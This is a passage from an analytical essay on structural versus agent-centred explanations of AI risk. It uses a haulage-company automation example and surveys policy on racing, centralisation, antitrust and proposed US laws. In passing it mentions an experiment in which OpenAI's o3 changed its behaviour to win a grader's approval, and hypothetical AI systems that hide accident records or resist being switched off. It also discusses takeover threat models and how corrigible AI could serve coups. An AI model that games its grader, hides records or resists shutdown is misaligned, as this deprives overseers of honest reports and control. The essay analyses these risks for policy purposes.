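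The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Elster that an explanation does not need a purposive actor if it supplies another mechanism, such as selection. For example, a few haulage companies might happen to employ fewer managers, charge less and grow, while the others close. After ten years, most of the surviving companies would have few managers, although none had set out to get rid of them and nobody had intended that outcome for the industry.

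Individualism has stronger and weaker versions. On the strictest version, only facts about individuals explain anything, but Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, doubts that many individualists believe this. Even Elster allowed social scientists to write about firms and nations as a harmless shorthand, or when they lacked better data. The weakest version allows a structural explanation if someone can show how people and their relations produce the structure, and Ylikoski thinks most of individualism's opponents could accept that. Bulle (2025), in *What Is Methodological Individualism?*, argues that the approach of Weber and other early individualists was never reductionist.

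Ylikoski also points out that game theory, a favourite example of individualism in practice, often explains outcomes by changing the rules of the game. The AI race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman does this. Each team chooses rationally, but the interesting results come from changing the number of teams, their enmity or what they know. The players are also teams rather than individual people. Individualists seldom object to models in which firms or states make the choices, and Ylikoski concludes that they care more about agency than about individuals.

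### Explanations that survive a change of personnel

Elster thought that a more detailed explanation was better in itself. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit attacked this assumption in a 1992 paper, *In Defence of Explanatory Ecumenism*. If smaller parts always made for better explanations, historians would have to explain events by brain cells instead of motives, and then by chemistry instead of brain cells.

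Jackson and Pettit's main example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, is a rise in crime after a rise in unemployment. An accurate list of everyone who lost a job, grew frustrated and committed a crime would leave out that, if those people had stayed honest, others would have offended in their place. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that includes this information a program explanation. Similarly, when water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, one particular group of molecules strikes the weak spot, but the boiling made it nearly certain that some molecules would.

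Christian List and Kai Spiekermann made the idea more precise in *Methodological individualism and holism in political science* (2013). On their account, a cause has to make a systematic difference, meaning that the effect follows when the cause is present and not when it is absent. They suggest that the Copenhagen climate summit failed partly because it had so many parties and no common interest. Somewhat different people in the same position would have failed too, so the details about individuals didn't make the difference.

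For the haulage company, the answer depends on the period considered. Suppose that when competition is strong, a keen finance director like Maria has a 70% chance each year of starting to automate management, and a cautious one has a 40% chance. When competition is weak, their yearly chances are 15% and 5%.

| Competition | Finance director | Starts within one year | Starts within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
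| Strong | Keen | 70% | 99.8% |
| Strong | Cautious | 40% | 92% |
| Weak | Keen | 15% | 56% |
| Weak | Cautious | 5% | 23% |

Under strong competition, replacing Maria with a cautious director lowers the one-year figure by 30 points but the five-year figure by only eight. Keeping Maria and weakening the competition lowers the five-year figure by 44 points. So Maria is a large part of the reason the company began in 2027, while competition is most of the reason it had begun by 2032. When competition is weak, though, the choice of director still matters a good deal after five years.

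Some critics of Jackson and Pettit add that which explanation is better depends on what it is used for. A regulator writing rules for the whole industry needs to know about the competition, while a court deciding whether Maria misled her board needs to know about her.

In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), the sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that people rely on structures when they act, and sustain them by acting. He objected to treating structure as an outside force on people. English speakers follow rules of grammar that they didn't choose, and the rules last only because people go on speaking that way. Friedrich Hayek, an individualist, had earlier described how a path forms in a wood. Each walker takes the easiest route and flattens the ground slightly for the next, until there is a path that nobody planned. Maria bought her software because a rival was faster, and once her company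 could also quote in seconds, every slower company was under more pressure to follow.

Margaret Archer, another sociologist, objected that this makes it hard to distinguish the effects of structure from the effects of what people do. She proposed separating the two by time, since people act under conditions that earlier people left them and then change those conditions for the people who follow. In the haulage case, that would mean measuring competition before Maria bought the software, because her purchase added to it.

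### When a structure is an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. People who play against a chess program, for example, expect it to protect its queen, though they know nothing about its code. Many philosophers who follow Dennett count something as an agent if treating it as one explains and predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 model took much the same approach. Researchers changed what the model believed about its grader, and its behaviour changed as one would expect if it wanted the grader's approval.

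List and Pettit apply the idea to organised groups in their book *Group Agency* (2011). List's *Group agency and social ontology* summarises their view that good social science often has to attribute beliefs and aims to a group, even though the group's agency rests on individuals. Their best-known argument comes from a puzzle about voting. Suppose the haulage company's three directors agree to hand pricing over to AI only if this would save money and they could reverse it later.

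| | Would it save money? | Could we reverse it? | Hand over pricing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By majority vote, the board accepts both conditions but rejects the handover of pricing that follows from them. To keep its views consistent, the board could vote only on the conditions and act on the result. It would then hand over pricing even though two of its three directors oppose this. The board's view on the handover would depend on its members' views about the two conditions rather than on their views about the handover itself. List and Pettit call this kind of dependence, in general, holistic supervenience, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Group Agency* explains as a group's whole set of views depending on its members' whole sets of views.

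Moen says that List and Pettit conclude that nobody can understand such a group's behaviour strictly in terms of its members' attitudes. But the second director could defeat the plan by pretending to think it would lose money. Anyone predicting the board's decision might still need to know how badly he wanted to stop it, which is the kind of detail individualists ask for.

Unlike a board, a market of rival hauliers has no procedure for forming views and removing contradictions. Critch offers a looser definition of an agent in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Informally, a process that runs on several agents is itself an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when somebody interferes with one of them. Both the hauliers' market and a group of friends walking to a restaurant would count as agents under this definition.

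Critch advises readers not to use this definition, and there is a good reason to agree. Suppose customers began paying extra for hauliers with human managers. If the market were an agent that wanted automation, we would expect it to find a way to keep automating, but the companies would probably start hiring managers. Saying that the market wants profit instead adds nothing to saying that each company wants it.

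The automated company is a better candidate. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares corporations with AI systems, since both can be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. By 2032 the haulage company is a corporation that an AI system runs. A safety inspector who wants to know whether it will hide its accident records will learn more by asking what the software is trying to achieve than by studying the price of freight. A process that nobody controlled could therefore produce an agent with a great deal of control.

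### Explaining a harm and blaming someone for it

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger argues against dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, and his argument concerns blame as well as explanation. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because most people will accept some risk to the world in return for a large personal benefit. He thinks neither label fits this behaviour, and common definitions partly support him. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, define accident risks as those from a "glitch, fault, or oversight", which hardly describes knowingly taking a risk.

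Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "structural" sounds more like an excuse than "accident" does, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger conceded that this was a good point but still worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to take more care, when their incentives would keep pushing them to take less.

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, didn't think calling something an "accident" excused anyone either. A driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident that is his fault. Byrnes wanted to keep a distinction between AI that does what its designers intended and AI that doesn't. But he agreed that accidents and misuse don't cover every case. Two countries' AI systems could kill everyone in a war while doing what their generals asked, even if neither country set out to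 misuse them.

Much of this dispute is about the connotations of words, and criminal law has more precise terms. Krueger's post includes a slide on legal notions of culpability. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, distinguishes four kinds. Maria would have acted purposely if she wanted the directors to lose control, and knowingly if she was practically certain that they would. She would have been reckless if she saw a serious risk and ignored it, and negligent if she failed to see a risk that she should have seen. Any of these could be true no matter how strong the competition was.

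Maria might say that if she hadn't bought the software, the next finance director would have. That could well be true, and it would be a reason to doubt that replacing her would have helped, but it is a poor excuse. Unemployment may make a rise in crime almost inevitable, but each burglar is still guilty of burglary. She would have a better defence if keeping the managers would have bankrupted the company and put 2,000 drivers out of work, but not if it would only have reduced profits by 2%. A structural explanation can therefore reduce a person's blame by showing how much pressure they were under. It can also show that other people share the blame, such as a minister who could have required human managers throughout the industry and decided not to.

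Sometimes no individual seems to deserve much blame. After the board's vote, two directors can say they opposed the handover, and another can say she honestly thought it was reversible. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that organised groups can bear responsibility beyond that of their members. On this view, a court could hold the company liable even when the case against each director is weak.

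This reasoning extends less clearly to AI. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that corporations and AI agents differ too much for either to be a model for the other. List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it moral or somebody had agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, calls the demand for moral AI too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality. A market is a much worse candidate for responsibility than a company or an AI system, because no court can question it or make it pay.

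### Making a structural claim testable

Saying that "competition made them do it" can be as empty as the explanations Elster attacked. To make a structural claim testable, an analyst should identify a feedback mechanism, predict what would happen if different people were in charge, and state a condition under which the claim would be false.

In haulage, the feedback might be that companies with human managers quote more slowly, lose contracts, and then have to cut staff and automate to win them back. Researchers could check each link separately, including whether customers care about getting a quote within seconds.

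Anyone making the claim should also state how much difference a change of personnel would make, and by when. They might predict that companies with cautious finance directors will automate no more than three years after the rest. Executives who die suddenly or change employers provide natural tests. In a 2003 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar found that executives who moved between companies took some of their habits with them, including how they invested and borrowed. This is good evidence against any claim that it never matters who is in charge.

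Such tests can sometimes be done without knowing what anyone was thinking. Violent crime fell sharply in the United States during the 1990s, and some researchers credited new police tactics. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that New York and San Francisco had similar falls despite very different policing. This counts against the police explanation without any information about criminals' motives, although the two cities could have had similar results for different reasons.

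The haulage claim would fail if companies that kept their managers did not lose customers. It would be doubtful if monopolies automated as fast as companies with rivals, since something other than competition would then have to explain the automation. Critch's Production Web describes a feedback loop, but until someone can say how much competitive pressure is tolerable, it is hard to know at what level of competition the story should fail. Krueger says that most existential risk from AI is structural, which sounds almost impossible to test. But he also expects reckless deployment by default without regulation, and he would have to change his explanation if companies were just as reckless under strict, well-enforced rules.

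Agency-centred claims also need to be testable. Someone who thinks an AI system secretly wants power can count disobedience as evidence and obedience as a trick. Their claim is testable only if they specify the circumstances in which the system would behave differently from one with the intended goal.

### Questions that need an agent

A forecaster could estimate how many haulage companies will lose control of their own decisions by 2040 without naming anyone who will cause it, just as an insurer can estimate next year's burglaries without naming a burglar. She would still need a rough idea of what people in those companies do and why, if only to check whether the managers could block the software, but none of those people has to control the outcome or even want it.

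An analyst has to identify an agent to predict how something will respond to interference. If a government orders a company to rehire its managers, the company might comply, sue or move abroad, depending on what its directors or its software are trying to achieve. For the same reason, market conditions alone are not enough to judge the danger of an AI system that resists being switched off.

Blame and compensation require a person or organisation that can answer for a decision, but prevention requires somebody with the power to act, who may have had no part in causing the harm. For example, a minister who never bought any software may be the only person who can change the rules for every haulier at once.

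## What each account recommends, and where the recommendations conflict

The rules a government should adopt depend on which danger it wants to reduce. People who fear an AI takeover mostly want alignment research, tests that could reveal an unintended goal, and ways to contain a system that fails those tests. People who worry about coups want checks on whoever commands AI. For example, a company could require several people to approve any change to a model's training, and an army could buy from independent suppliers and audit each model for hidden loyalties.

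Most proposals for addressing races and gradual disempowerment bind every competitor at once or change what is profitable. They include agreements to slow down, liability for harm, and taxes on automated companies. The remedies for accumulative risk build slack and separation into systems, through measures such as spare capacity on power lines, automatic pauses in trading, and staff who can still run a grid by hand.

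Some of these remedies work only alongside others. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain why in *Against racing to AGI*, using a simple model from Carlsmith. A developer's safety range covers the AI systems it could run safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable system it has built. Alignment research extends the range, and testing shows whether the frontier is about to pass it. If it is, the developer has to be able to stop. But if stopping would mean losing its customers to a rival, it may release a model it knows is dangerous.

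The value of resilience depends less on a correct diagnosis, because spare capacity helps whatever causes the first failure. But resilience can't restore influence that people have already lost, and somebody has to pay for equipment that sits idle in most years.

### Better alignment and worse misuse

Preventing AI takeovers can make it easier for people to stage coups with AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this conflict. The paper defines AGI as AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. An AGI with the wrong goals might take power from everyone, while one that reliably obeyed its operators could help them seize power. A would-be dictator needs alignment research to succeed because he can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores his instructions.

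Developers could in principle escape the problem by aligning AI with the interests of everybody it might affect, but whoever can retrain the system can change whose interests it serves. One common method trains a model to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Another, constitutional AI, replaces the human ratings with feedback from a language model. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, which introduced the method, acknowledges that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

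The danger depends on who has access. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to trick it, but retraining it requires more access, and editing its internal activity usually requires the weights. The developer's staff can do all three, as can anyone who steals the weights or downloads published ones.

Some safety proposals make this conflict worse. Bengio and colleagues want AI with less agency, but a system with no aims of its own can't object to a coup. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning it lets people change its goals, but a corrigible system could accept changes from whoever seized control of it. A system trained to refuse illegal orders would be safer in a coup. But it might also refuse a lawful order it misjudged, and the Pentagon objected to much milder limits than that.

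None of this justifies leaving AI misaligned, because better alignment can reduce the overall risk even if it makes a coup more likely. Suppose it cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of a coup from 5% to 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one falls from 24% to 19%. If both outcomes are equally bad, better alignment would do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of a coup above about 16%.

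Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion about current techniques speculative because they examined only a few. They also point to work with less downside, such as making models harder to trick. They think social measures can usually reduce one risk without increasing the other. These measures include slower AI races, outside assessments, clearer liability and checks on customers' identities.

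That seems right for outside assessments, but other social measures involve trade-offs as serious as those of technical measures. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves discuss the trade-off in publishing a model's weights. Publication stops a few companies from monopolising the model and helps independent safety researchers, but it also gives more potential attackers access to it and makes it harder to keep aligned.

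### One project or several

Merging the leading laboratories into one public project would end the race between them. It would also give a plotter a single organisation to capture, and nobody else would have a comparable system to resist with.

Which danger matters more depends on how risky each project is. We can extend the five-laboratory example from the opening calculation by assuming that a coup has a 10% chance if there is only one project and 2% if there are five.

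| Chance that each project causes a disaster | Total risk with five projects | Total risk with one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 37% |
| 4% | 20% | 14% |
| 1% | 7% | 11% |

On these assumptions, merging is better if each project has more than about a 2% chance of causing a disaster. This helps explain why people who expect misalignment by default are often drawn to centralisation, while people who think alignment is going fairly well worry about who would run the merged project.

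A merger would change these chances too. With no domestic rival, the project could spend longer on safety. But a national project, especially one meant to win, might frighten other governments into starting their own, replacing a race between American companies with a race between states. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

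Shared safety rules would provide some of the benefit without creating a single target. A public project could also divide control, for instance by giving a court or legislative committee the power to suspend it, though that would work only if the project's staff obeyed the order.

### When slowing down together breaks the law

Companies could stay independent and agree to slow down, but competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that they allege the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that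 safety work did not have to wait for one.

The subscribers have some reason to be suspicious, because a delay to new models also protects sales of the old ones, and executives who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices. But saying in public that everyone should slow down is different from promising a competitor to slow down, and a company might say it because it wants Congress to act.

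Most of the experts who responded in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could protect talks between companies about testing methods or stolen weights. It would do less to protect an agreement to delay products, which is the measure most needed in a race but also the most suspect under competition law.

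Legislation avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't require companies to agree with one another, and it also binds those that would never have joined a voluntary pact. But regulators can't set a sensible limit on the pace of AI development without knowing how fast AI is improving. Representative Whitesides's office describes a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. The bill responds to the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The bill wouldn't by itself slow companies down, but it could make a later limit easier to enforce.

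### The strongest case for racing

No one can bind the United States and China the way a government can bind the companies on its territory. Suppose the two countries agree to slow down and one of them cheats, using methods that need less computing power than the inspectors expect. Its AI becomes so good at research, manufacturing and war that that country gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate everyone else. The country that kept its promise may never get another chance to compete.

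On this view, a large lead is also good for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country well ahead of its rivals could take time to work on alignment without being overtaken, which a country in a close race could not do. Slowing down might not help safety research much, because researchers learn most about aligning advanced AI by studying advanced AI, which could also do some of the research. And if the benefits include cures for common diseases, more people will die of those diseases with each year of delay.

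Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is in no country's interest. One reason is that the winner would face most of the dangers too. Even if its AI were aligned, its own leaders could misuse it, its citizens could gradually lose their influence, and a frightened rival could attack before the race ended.

They also doubt that winning would bring dominance. A country on its thirtieth generation of AI might overwhelm one on its fifteenth, but probably not one on its twenty-ninth. Large leads are hard to keep, because rivals can train models on the leader's outputs or steal its weights. Observers generally put AI companies' computer security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

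Racing also uses up the time that the winner was supposed to spend on safety. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Advanced AI could speed up their work, but a country in a close race has a strong reason to use that AI to build its successor instead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the choice of whether to race with payoffs for two countries. Each gets 5 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each country does best by copying the other. They say the order of the numbers matters more than their size, but changing them shows what the argument depends on.

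| Payoffs | When holding back is the better choice |
|---|---|
| As given | If the rival has less than a 67% chance of racing |
| Being left behind is worth −5 instead of 0 | If the rival has less than a 25% chance of racing |
| Mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 5 | Never |
| A race between both is worth −1 instead of 1 | Always |

They value mutual restraint at 3 after counting the dangers of racing and the doubts about dominance, but before adding the benefits of cooperation. At that stage, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether countries can cooperate and check on each other, unless a race is so dangerous that being left behind would be better, a possibility they leave open.

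The chance that a rival will race isn't fixed either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments had invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of the leading models. If that was right, a country that raced to protect itself could start the race it feared. This is their best reply to Aschenbrenner, though the argument weakens as governments invest more.

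Deterrence is a third option. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should threaten to sabotage any rival project that neared superintelligence, starting with covert action and cyberattacks and using missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but are unsure whether it is wise. Sabotage can't stop people from finding better algorithms, and a false belief about what a data centre was doing could start a war. Sabotage would also reduce resilience if the data centre ran hospital and payroll systems too.

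### What current measures act on

Existing laws and proposals mostly act on models and the companies that develop them.

| Measure | Mainly acts on | Largely leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk | The model | Connections between less capable systems |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | An agent, the developer | The speed of development |
| MONITOR Act (US bill) | The model, through approval before release | Use inside the company |
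| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | The model and the developer's incentives | Foreign competitors |
| US and Chinese statements on human control | Agents, the people who command AI | States' reasons for wanting faster weapons |

Structural writers generally use "systemic risk" for risks that arise from connections between parts of a system. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead defines it as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that could significantly affect the EU market and spread through the products that use those models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk for other reasons, including how many businesses use it.

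Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in 2025 includes loss of control among the risks developers should consider, so the EU takes AI takeover seriously. But a market crash caused jointly by hundreds of trading agents built on small models might not count as a systemic risk under the Act, although it is almost exactly what structural writers mean by the term.

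*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. Laws in California and New York already take this approach. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but companies still face pressure to promise less than their rivals.

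*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers' work. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which would have given larger developers more duties. That version set a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Trahan's office (2026). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be fined up to about 0.7% of that revenue for a violation that lasted a whole year. The July bill also called for a yearly report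 on whether the independent organisations remained independent of the industry, a sensible precaution if developers choose and pay them.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would help against a model that is dangerous in customers' hands, but less against a coup by the developer's own executives, who could use the model without releasing it.

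The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, and is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, the sponsors call it a floor that states could build on. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

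The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, and a month's delay would halve that chance at a cost of $40 million. A liable company would wait, because it expects to save $50 million in damages, but a company that isn't liable would only lose $40 million by waiting. Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because the damage may exceed what the company can pay, and nobody can sue after a successful takeover.

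The most structural part of the draft would let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. A limit on every American developer would change the incentives that a single company's pause leaves in place, though foreign developers could continue. The limit might also come too late, because most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI could probably replace a company's human researchers by then.

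All three proposals would make it harder for a reckless company to release a dangerous model. They would also give a government more influence over the companies that supply its AI, which could help a head of government who is planning a coup. Requiring a court to review each order to block a model would reduce this danger but slow the response to an emergency.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss who should command AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping talked about it in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions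 made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

A rule like this would rule out the version of Critch's Flash War in which machines retaliate automatically, but not the version in which people with a few minutes to decide believe a false warning. It also wouldn't limit which people are in control, since a dictator with an obedient robot army would still be keeping AI under human control. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes a more practical step from an earlier summit in September, when the United States announced a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents. Officials could use it to ask whether an alarming event was a malfunction before responding.
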